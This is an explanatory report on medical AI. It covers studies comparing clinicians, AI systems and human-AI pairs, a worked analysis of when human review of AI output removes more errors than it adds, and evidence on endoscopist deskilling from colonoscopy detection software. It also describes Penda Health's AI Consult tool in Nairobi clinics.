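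### Why a pair can beat the doctor and lose to the AI

In the Hindustan Times article *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, Rajiva Gupta, a hospital consultant in India, cites an analysis of 52 studies. He writes that clinicians using AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but that fewer than half of the pairings beat both the clinician and the AI working separately, and some did worse.

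Gupta does not name the analysis, but it is almost certainly *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), which pooled 52 studies from clinical settings. Its abstract supports the direction of the result he reports. It concludes that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that the pair "rarely achieves full complementarity", meaning that the two together rarely outperform both the clinician alone and the AI alone. "Rarely" is stronger than "fewer than half", and the two exact figures come only from Gupta's account.

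Both findings can be true if the AI is more accurate than the doctor. Suppose a doctor alone is right in 75% of cases, the AI alone in 85%, and the two together in 82%. The AI has improved the doctor's accuracy by seven points, but the doctor's changes have made the AI's answers three points less accurate. A hospital that compares the pair only with the unaided doctor would miss that loss.

The same pattern appears outside medicine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. The medical reference service epocrates, in an account of the case for autonomous AI, reports that working together improved results when the humans were better than the model and made them worse when the model was better. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians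 using LLMs did not consistently outperform LLMs alone, but describes the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain.

Liu and colleagues also found that pairs did better when the clinician saw the case and the AI's output together than when one followed the other. This seems to conflict with Hanhart and Zohar's advice that trainees should record their own reading first. A possible explanation is that clinicians follow the output more often when they see it immediately. That would raise their average score as long as the AI is usually right, but it would not make them any better at noticing when it is wrong.

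Most of these studies count correct answers over a short period. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, which covers 140 studies, found that researchers seldom measured what happened to patients.

### AI alone against physicians in 2026

As LLMs have improved, it has become more pressing to know whether the AI performs better than the clinician working with it. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared models in OpenAI's o1 series with physicians on several sets of written cases and on real records from a Boston emergency department. *Science* published a revised version in 2026.

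In the emergency department test, o1 and two senior physicians read the records of 79 patients at three moments and listed likely diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists and could rarely tell which came from an AI. The preprint reports the share of patients for whom the list contained the correct diagnosis or one very close to it.

| | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
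| Triage on arrival | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| First assessment by a doctor | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

o1 was right about nine more patients than the better of the two physicians at triage, and about three more at admission. The *Science* version covers 76 patients and reports a similar gap at triage, 67.1% for o1 against 55.3% for the physician.

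The preprint's results are more mixed than its claim of "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment". On five cases about treatment decisions, the model's median score was 86%, compared with 34% for physicians using ordinary references. On six difficult diagnostic cases, its lead over physicians could have been due to chance. It was also not significantly better at listing the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous ones that a doctor must consider early. For a patient in an emergency department, listing those diagnoses may matter more than the overall score.

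A second comparison, *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), describes MIRA, an AI agent that works inside a simulated hospital record system. MIRA questions a simulated patient by chat, orders tests, makes a diagnosis, prescribes drugs and books operations. The simulated patient is another LLM, which answers from the history in a real patient's notes. MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases correctly. Four fully qualified specialists working in the same system were right in 78.1% of cases, and six other doctors, most of them still in training, in 71.1%.

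The doctors and MIRA had the same information, but the conditions may have suited MIRA better. Doctors usually order blood tests in ready-made panels. In this study they had to pick each test separately from a list of 246, because the researchers had left out the panels to make the task harder for the AI. The specialists requested 28% of the blood tests that the real patients had received, and MIRA requested 51%. Some of the specialists' errors may therefore have been due to the tedious ordering process rather than poor judgement.

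The choice of cases also made the task narrower than emergency medicine. Every patient had one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis or pneumonia, and the real hospital had admitted them all. Emergency doctors also see people with other conditions, several illnesses at once, or nothing serious. In a separate test with 80 constructed cases, MIRA admitted every patient who needed admission, but also 30% of those with a blood clot in the lung who could have gone home. The real patients' records came from a research database that might have been in the underlying models' training data, so Ferber and colleagues say their results could be an upper bound.

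Written cases also leave out much of what a clinician does, because someone has already examined the patient, decided which symptoms mattered and put them into words. In TechTarget's *AI shows promise in clinical reasoning, but human oversight remains critical*, Thomas Buckley, a lead author on the *Science* paper, says that doctors may need to examine a patient or look at images, which is still hard or impossible for AI. In the same article, David Liebovitz of Northwestern Medicine also mentions tone of voice and body language. Real patients may forget to mention a medicine or hide how much they drink, but a simulated patient who answers from tidy notes does not.

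These gaps don't mean that doctors would do better in a fairer comparison. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* points out that MIRA runs on already outdated models, and newer ones would probably do better on the same cases. But neither study had doctors check the AI's answers, so neither shows whether review would have improved them.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

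A reviewer can fix the AI's mistakes but can also replace correct answers with wrong ones. The table illustrates this with hypothetical figures for 10,000 cases. The AI is wrong in 5% of them, and the reviewer catches 40% of the errors and wrongly overrides 2% of the correct answers. The table also shows the results if the AI improves and is wrong in only 2%.

| | AI wrong in 5% | AI wrong in 2% |
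|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 500 | 200 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 200 | 80 |
| Errors that remain | 300 | 120 |
| Correct answers wrongly overridden | 190 | 196 |
| Errors after review | 490 (4.9%) | 316 (3.2%) |

The reviewer does a great deal of work to lower the error rate from 5% to 4.9% with the weaker AI, and raises it from 2% to about 3.2% with the better one. The 40% catch rate lies between those of the moderately and the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study, so it is not especially pessimistic.

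The general condition follows from the same steps. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *w* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overrides. The error rate after review is:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Review helps if this is smaller than *e*, which means that the errors caught must outnumber the errors added:

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*w*, or *e* > *w* / (*c* + *w*)

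In the example, review lowers the error rate only if the AI is wrong in more than 0.02 / 0.42, or about 4.8%, of cases. This is the same as requiring that more than half of the reviewer's overrides be right. In the first column, 200 of 390 overrides are right, and in the second, only 80 of 276 are.

The threshold depends on the ratio of *w* to *c*, so a reviewer who misses most errors can still be useful. For example, a reviewer who catches 10% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 1 in 1,000 of its correct answers lowers the overall error rate if the AI is wrong in more than about 1% of cases.

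The formula treats every error as equally bad, and it assumes that a reviewer who rejects a wrong answer then finds the right one. The first assumption is often wrong. In Earnshaw and colleagues' study, the reviewers who checked DERM's benign results found four missed cancers but caused 76 unnecessary appointments. If every error counted equally, that review did more harm than good, but most people would accept 19 unnecessary appointments to find one cancer, especially a dangerous one. If catching an error does ten times as much good as a wrong override does harm, the threshold in the worked example falls from 4.8% to about 0.5%, and review is worthwhile even for the better AI.

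### What an override rate can hide

A hospital usually doesn't know *e*, *c* or *w*, but it does know how often clinicians reject the AI's recommendations, and some people treat that as a measure of safety. The World Economic Forum's *The trust gap* calls override rates a "practical signal of model reliability", citing a study in which clinicians overrode 1.7% of predictions from a transparent, trustworthy system and more than 73% of those from an opaque one. The article also says that these rates measured clinicians' scepticism, which, like trust, may or may not match how well the tool performs.

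Two invented hospitals show the problem. Each handles 10,000 cases.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 100 (1%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Share of errors caught | 80% | 10% |
| Share of correct answers overridden | 1% | 0.9% |
| Overrides | 179 (1.8%) | 181 (1.8%) |
| Errors after review | 119 (1.2%) | 981 (9.8%) |

A hospital with a good tool and an attentive reviewer can have the same override rate as a hospital with a poor tool and a reviewer who approves nearly everything. Physicians' agreement with the AI in Utah's experiment with prescription renewals could likewise mean that the AI performed well and the physicians checked it carefully, or that it performed poorly and they approved its output anyway.

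Someone can tell the hospitals apart by slipping in test cases whose correct answers are known. If each hospital adds 50 cases in which the AI's recommendation is wrong, the reviewer at A should catch about 40 and the reviewer at B about 5, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Each hospital also needs test cases with correct recommendations, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 50 errors. Reviewers override correct recommendations less often, so measuring how often they do takes many more cases.

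The planted errors have to resemble the tool's real ones, because a reviewer may easily spot a drug dose that is ten times too high and still miss a plausible but mistaken diagnosis. Staff must also be able to withdraw the test cases before anyone acts on them. Measuring how often the tool is wrong requires independent experts to check a random sample of its real output, since a test of reviewers does not measure this.

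### Price's case against relying on the individual clinician

W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks the present system puts too much responsibility on individual clinicians, according to a summary of his article in The Regulatory Review, *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*. He says some flaws cannot be seen from a single case. One algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays worked well at the hospital that developed it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. A doctor looking at one X-ray could not have known this.

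Regulators and hospitals are supposed to find such flaws, but according to Price, both leave much of the work to clinicians. FDA guidance expects clinicians to be able to review the basis for a recommendation and apply their own judgement. Smaller hospitals often lack the staff and equipment to test a tool themselves. Clinicians are then the last check, although most have little time or training in AI. Price expects medical schools to improve the training, but not to eliminate automation bias under pressure.

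While clinicians remain in the loop, Price wants hospitals to give them limited, clearly defined tasks, with training and support. In the longer term, he wants developers to test AI as an independent tool, including for use in places with few medical experts, and he wants specialists to audit random samples of its output after release.

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) adds that clinicians have an incentive to agree with the AI even when they doubt it. It describes a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule harmless on ultrasound, while the AI flags it as probably cancer. Accepting the AI's answer may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Rejecting it means documenting the reasons and reassuring the patient, and the specialist may be liable for the delay if the AI turns out to be right. A low override rate may therefore partly reflect fear of being sued.

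The best argument for having clinicians review AI output is that people and AI make different mistakes. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, in which combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than either kind alone. If a doctor and a model rarely fail on the same patient, each can correct the other, even if the model is better on average. A clinician may also have information that the software lacks, as the emergency nurse Adam Hart did about his dialysis patient.

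But this defence supports only review in which the clinician's opinion is at least partly independent of the AI's, because otherwise the second opinion adds no information. Dratsch's radiologists lost much of their independence once they saw a suggestion. The study of collectives also used written cases, and it does not show that a hurried doctor who reads the AI's answer first would do as well. The safety net in the German PRAIM study came closer to independent review, because it held back its alerts until the radiologist had read the image.

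Price is probably right that a clinician's approval is weak evidence of safety when nobody has measured how many errors that clinician catches. His alternative requires good evidence that the AI is safe on its own. The makers of IDx-DR supplied much of that evidence for eye screening, but tests of general diagnostic AI have so far used written and simulated cases. The random audits he proposes, like other checks after the fact, would mainly protect later patients.

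### What training and interface changes have achieved

Training has not solved the problem. All the physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had taken the 20-hour course, and wrong advice still lowered their scores considerably. Untrained physicians might have done worse, but the trial did not include any. Training may be more useful for helping doctors benefit from correct advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors gain more from an LLM when they have been taught to use it, though that study also found signs of over-reliance. Training also cannot preserve a reviewer's unaided skill if daily use of the tool erodes it.

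*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), by the same team in Pakistan, then tested a change to what physicians saw on the screen. In the study, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half saw only the advice. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a red, amber or green light and a numerical accuracy rating. The rating was the average judgement of three LLMs from different model families.

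Physicians with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is a useful gain for a change that needs no additional staff, although the interval includes a very small effect. It is unclear which cue helped, because the physicians saw both together.

If the coloured light caused most of the improvement, the physicians may have become better at following a second machine rather than at finding errors themselves. That could still help patients, provided the second machine is right. The researchers had inserted the errors, so other LLMs could probably recognise many of them. Those LLMs would be less likely to recognise a mistake that LLMs tend to share, and a doctor who saw a green light beside it might check the answer less carefully than with no light.

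## Colonoscopy and the loss of unaided skill

A clinician who checks a machine's work needs to be able to do that work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) suggested that regular use of AI can weaken this ability within months. It reported that experienced Polish doctors working without AI found fewer precancerous growths after their clinics had introduced it than before. Other researchers have since looked for the same effect and not found it.

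### What the software does

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing the camera. The main aim is often to find and remove adenomas, which are polyps that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyses the live video and puts a box around anything that looks like a polyp, as a researcher explained to The Hospitalist. The endoscopist is the human in the loop, who decides whether the marked area is a polyp and whether to remove it. The software can only mark what the camera shows, so the endoscopist still has to look behind the folds of the bowel.

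The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Health services use it to judge quality because patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. In one large trial, about a quarter of endoscopists fell short of the recommended rate.

### More adenomas, but perhaps not fewer cancers

Randomised trials mostly favour the software. Patient Care Online's *AGA Issues Guideline on AI Technology in Colonoscopy* (2025) summarises 44 of them, with more than 30,000 participants. The detection rate was 44.8% with the software and 37.4% without. Results from routine practice have been less consistent. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a randomised trial among very experienced endoscopists, found no benefit.

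The largest test in routine care took place in the US Veterans Health Administration, which gave the software to randomly selected hospitals. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared 42 sites that received it with 97 that did not. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the sites that received the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. Dominitz told GI & Hepatology News, in *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, that even endoscopists who had started above 65% improved, although he had expected weaker ones to gain most.

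The benefit to patients is less clear. Much of the extra detection is of tiny adenomas, many of which would never become cancer. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown fewer bowel cancers or deaths. It also reports that endoscopists who use the software remove 11–39% more polyps that turn out not to be precancerous. The American Gastroenterological Association's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* makes no recommendation for or against the software, citing very low certainty about long-term outcomes.

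*AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (GI & Hepatology News, 2026) describes a more hopeful result from an analysis of American health records. Cancers diagnosed between examinations were nearly half as common with AI as in earlier practice. But colonoscopy may have improved in other ways over the same years, so AI may not explain the whole difference.

### The Polish study

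The four Polish centres were taking part in the ACCEPT trial, which switched the software on for some days and off for others. This allowed Budzyń and colleagues to compare unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software arrived, to give staff time to get used to it. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years' experience.

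| | Examinations | With an adenoma or cancer | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The researchers then adjusted for the patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, such as bleeding or weight loss, and for differences between endoscopists. The adjusted odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). From a starting rate of 28.4%, that corresponds to about 21.5%, so these factors did not explain the decline.

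The rate of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed almost the same at about 6 per 100 examinations. Endoscopists found cancer in six patients before and eight after. It is therefore unclear whether the missing polyps matter, as it is for the extra polyps found with the software.

### Did the software cause the decline?

Budzyń and colleagues think that endoscopists who get used to the software's prompts may become less motivated and focused without them. An earlier experiment found that endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they used such software, which fits this explanation. Detection also fell at all four centres, and doctors with decades of experience would not normally get worse within a few months.

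However, the patients changed during the study. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period, and the centres used the free capacity to see people on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested to Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the heavier workload might explain the result. The total workload may have risen much less than this count, because the extra examinations partly replaced screening that the study did not include.

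A change in the mix of patients is harder to dismiss as an explanation. The researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients had been referred, so they could not fully adjust for the reason for referral. If the waiting-list patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen without any change in the endoscopists' skill.

The results with the software on add to this doubt. In a randomised trial, the same product raised detection by about 20%, which would have taken the Polish rate from 28% to about 34%. The actual rate with the software on was 25.3%, lower than before the software arrived, though that difference could be due to chance. The endoscopists may have lost more skill than the software could make up for, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The study had no comparison with a similar centre that never received the software, which would have helped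 to distinguish these explanations.

One centre also strongly influenced the result. Its rate fell from 39.7% to 27.6%. The combined rate at the other three fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, a smaller decline that could be due to chance. A centre with an unusually high rate in one three-month period will often have a lower one in the next, whatever equipment it uses. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

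The researchers became more cautious as the debate went on. They first told The Hospitalist that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior". In December 2025, the journal that published the study ran several letters about it, including *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), which has the same title as the study. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described the work as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to determine "whether this effect is genuine".

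If the deskilling is real, some earlier trials may have overestimated the software's benefit. In many of them, the same endoscopists worked with and without AI, so deskilling could have lowered the control group's results. The Veterans study is less open to this problem because its control sites did not have the software, and it still found a gain. Deskilled control groups are therefore unlikely to explain the whole benefit.

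### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after their use of the software. Mori also co-authored the Polish study. The researchers measured how often endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, excluding tiny polyps of uncertain importance.

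| | Before | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6 endoscopists) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7 endoscopists) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced group's odds of finding such a polyp were 0.93 times as high after the software was removed as before it was introduced (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This is compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points in the detection rate to a rise of about two. The result is hard to reconcile with a loss as large as the Polish study's main estimate, but it does not rule out a smaller one.

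The two studies also tested different situations. The Polish endoscopists kept switching between working with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors have worked without the software for a while. Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the software much, because they gained nothing from it. The Polish situation is more relevant to a hospital worried about outages, whose doctors would lose the software suddenly after using it every day.

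In Japan, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists for three years at a hospital where half the examination rooms had computer-aided detection software. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that the study included 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies. Unaided detection did not decline, and endoscopists who started with high detection rates continued to improve. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this the "first robust evidence" that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists, but noted that the research team included developers of the software.

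Three years is a more useful period than three months, but it also gives endoscopists time to improve through ordinary practice, which could hide a loss of skill. The patients in rooms with and without AI may also have differed. Endoscopists found 31 invasive cancers in the group examined without AI and 16 in the equally large group examined with it. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team attributes this mainly to patient differences that its matching had missed. Such differences could also have affected the trend in unaided detection.

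Deskilling among experienced endoscopists is therefore plausible but unproven. The Norwegian and Japanese results make a large, lasting loss of skill less likely. However, none of these studies randomly assigned endoscopists to work with or without the software and then tested the unaided skill of both groups.

### Trainees who may never learn

The worry for trainees is that they will never acquire the unaided skill (never-skilling), rather than that they will lose it (deskilling). Dominitz asked whether trainees would learn "to look for green boxes rather than to look for polyps". An editorial on his study, quoted in Calafiore's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (2026), warned that the software could be a crutch that hides a trainee's weaknesses until it is removed.

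The inexperienced Norwegians did better while they had the software, but after adjustment their later unaided performance was about the same as at the start. They had apparently neither learned from the software nor lost skill by using it. However, three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase, so the study could easily have missed a modest change. All seven had also done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began, so the results are poor evidence about people who learn with AI from their first day.

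In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this. They compared endoscopists trained with AI to others trained conventionally, and concluded that AI training improved their later work. This is encouraging, but the study included only six endoscopists, so differences in talent or teaching could easily have affected the result.

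Other specialties offer even less direct evidence. *Augmentation or erosion* found only one study that directly measured deskilling from medical AI, the Polish one. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which readers became worse at detecting cancer when they expected AI support. That shows a change in effort or attention, which might disappear as soon as they stopped expecting help. Dratsch's experiment did not test whether AI had stopped inexperienced radiologists from learning to read mammograms. Pilots' manual flying suffers when they rely heavily on automation, which makes deskilling in medicine more plausible but does not show how common it is.

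### A weaker check and a weaker fallback

Van de Sande and colleagues argue that losing some skills may be acceptable. An endoscopist who spends less effort scanning each image for polyps can concentrate on exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding what to do about each polyp. They call this skill reallocation and compare it with the use of calculators. In their view, reallocation becomes unsafe when an institution fails to preserve the skills that staff need if the software is unavailable or wrong.

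Those abilities can decline without much effect on the results hospitals normally see. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 patients have an adenoma, and the software marks it in 80% of them. An endoscopist working alone finds the adenoma in 75% of the 400, and in the same share of the patients whose adenoma the software misses. The table shows what happens if the endoscopist's unaided skill falls by a fifth, to 60%, assuming the endoscopist accepts every correct mark.

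| Patients in whom an adenoma is found | Original skill | Reduced skill |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopist alone | 300 | 240 |
| Endoscopist with software | 380 | 368 |

With the software on, the detection rate falls from 38.0% to 36.8%, which a hospital might not notice. But the endoscopist and the software both miss adenomas in 32 patients instead of 20. During an outage, the endoscopist would miss adenomas in 160 patients instead of 100. By the formula in the previous section, such a decline in skill could make review do more harm than good. Nursing bodies have a similar concern about the erosion of nurses' judgement.

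Losing unaided skill would matter most for the polyps that the software is weakest at detecting. Sessile serrated lesions are flat polyps that can also become cancer, and the Veterans study found no improvement in their detection with AI. The Polish study's main measure did not include them. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that any deskilling could be greater for these lesions because finding them takes more mental effort.

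### Proposed remedies

Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule regular practice with the software off, either in routine work or in simulation. In another letter in the same exchange, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov recommend such sessions for trainees, along with formal tests of competence. But the Polish centres were already switching the software off on some days, and their endoscopists did 47% of the later examinations in the study without it. If the decline was deskilling, working without AI about half the time did not prevent it. Practice with feedback on missed polyps might do better.

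If the pooled trial results hold, endoscopists would find adenomas in about seven fewer patients in every 100 on days when they practise without the software. Simulation with recorded videos would avoid these missed adenomas, but it cannot fully reproduce handling the camera.

Hanhart and Zohar recommend that trainees record their own judgement before seeing the AI's. This suits a mammogram better than a live video, where the software's box appears almost immediately. An endoscopist could inspect each part of the bowel unaided and then again with the software, but this would lengthen the examination. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori suggest that "cognitive-forcing" techniques, which make people think before they accept advice, might help. The Pakistani trial of on-screen cues tested a related idea, but it measured how well doctors used AI advice, not their unaided skill afterwards.

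Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. This would reveal the decline hidden in the example's combined figures, but it takes a lot of data. An endoscopist who finds adenomas in 28 of 100 unaided examinations could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 19% to 37%. A hospital would need about 800 unaided examinations in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%, so it would usually have to pool results from many endoscopists.

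None of the colonoscopy studies tested whether these measures preserve skill. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which endoscopists would work for periods with and without the software, in random order. Researchers could also assign one of the measures to some of the endoscopists and compare the two groups' unaided detection at the end.

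## An AI safety check in Nairobi's primary care clinics

AI Consult, a tool used by Penda Health in Nairobi, leaves decisions to the clinician and looks for mistakes, whereas in most of the arrangements described so far a clinician checks the software's output. Penda is a social enterprise whose 16 clinics record more than 1,000 patient visits a day. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year supervised internship. AI Consult sends their notes to GPT-4o, an older LLM from OpenAI, and warns the officers if something looks wrong.

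### One visit, field by field

WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit by a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold.

In such a visit, the officer types the complaint and vital signs into the electronic record. When she moves to another field, the system sends what she has entered so far to the model, along with a summary of local guidelines and examples of what counts as serious. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports an average response time of less than three seconds. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow signal means a moderate concern, and the officer can open or ignore it. A red signal means a possible danger to the patient and appears as a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, although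 she can leave her decision unchanged.

Njeri got a yellow warning that the boy's heart rate was high and that she should check his heart. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. The software repeats its check after the officer records the examination, the tests, the diagnosis and the medicines, and again if she changes an entry.

Penda first considered running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, officers had often explained the plan to the patient and felt uncomfortable changing it. An earlier version ran only when the officer clicked a button, and officers used it in only about 60% of visits.

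The officer records her own judgement before she sees the AI's, as Hanhart and Zohar recommend for trainees. But the software can check only what she types, and its green tick is weak reassurance. In the first study of the tool, physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the last check on treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red.

### Fewer errors, after coaching

Korom and colleagues studied the tool's introduction at 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Penda randomly assigned half the officers in each clinic to have AI Consult, so 57 officers had the tool and 49 did not. For the second group, the software ran silently and logged the warnings it would have given. The paper reports 39,849 visits in total, though the visits in its two groups add up to 39,579.

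A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. They saw the notes, test results, diagnosis and treatment plan, but did not know that the study involved AI. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The table covers the main period, from March onwards. The error rates are approximate, calculated from the reductions the paper reports.

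| Errors in | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed on whether there was an error. Their agreement was only "fair", at 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement would not favour the AI group, but a shared preference for fuller notes would, because by the end of the study the typical note was about 600 characters long with AI Consult and 490 without it.

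The tool made much less difference in its first month. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, about the same as in the group that could not see the warnings. Penda then appointed respected colleagues in each clinic as coaches and taught officers to write their notes during the visit instead of afterwards. It also told each officer how often they left red warnings unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with unresolved warnings fell to 20% with AI Consult and stayed at 40% without it. Officers with AI Consult made 4.3% fewer treatment errors than those without it in the first month, a difference that could be due to chance, and 12.7% fewer after that.

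Coaching probably helped, but engineers also made the software faster and more reliable during the first month, so the study cannot separate the two effects. Ranking officers by unresolved warnings also pressures them to obey warnings that are wrong. One officer complained that the software flagged injections in red even after the notes showed that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. An officer worried about their ranking might give in, much as the supervising nurse in Nevada deferred to the sepsis protocol.

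Korom and colleagues also think the officers learned from the tool. The share of visits in which any part's first check was red fell from 45% to 35% with AI Consult and did not fall without it. This is the opposite of the deskilling that researchers feared in colonoscopy. But the officers may partly have learned to write notes that avoided a red result, and nobody tested them with the tool switched off.

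### OpenAI's role and the two deaths

OpenAI paid for the study, helped analyse and report it, and selected the physician raters. Of the 18 authors, 7 worked for OpenAI and 10 for Penda. The raters were not told which group they were rating, which helped guard against bias, but both organisations had an interest in a good result, so an independent trial was needed.

The study found no clear benefit to patients. Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, and fewer than 40% answered. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

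One patient in each group died in a case that staff reported as a safety concern. The first was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, for whom the software had issued several red warnings. It is unclear whether the officer saw them, because the pop-ups did not appear reliably in the early weeks. The second was a young adult with chest pain, for whom the software had logged red warnings that the officer could not see. The paper says both deaths might have been prevented if officers had seen and followed the warnings. This may be right, but almost half of all visits in the comparison group began with a red warning, so a red warning before a death is weaker evidence than it seems that the death was preventable.

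### The randomised trial

Four days after the first study ended, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues began a trial of AI Consult's effect on patients. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. They published the trial in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.

The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no role in the trial's design, analysis or publication. Two of the investigators held stock options in Penda.

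The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or having a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants who did not know which group a patient was in made follow-up calls on days 3 and 14. Two of six Kenyan family physicians then independently judged each reported event.

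Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common with AI Consult, after adjusting for differences between officers and clinics.

| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Hospital admission or death | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |
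| Better rating for diagnosis | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Better rating for treatment plan | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Correct use of antibiotics in fever | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 0.85 | 0.67 to 1.08 |
| Diagnosis of malnutrition in young children | 0.91 | 0.50 to 1.64 |

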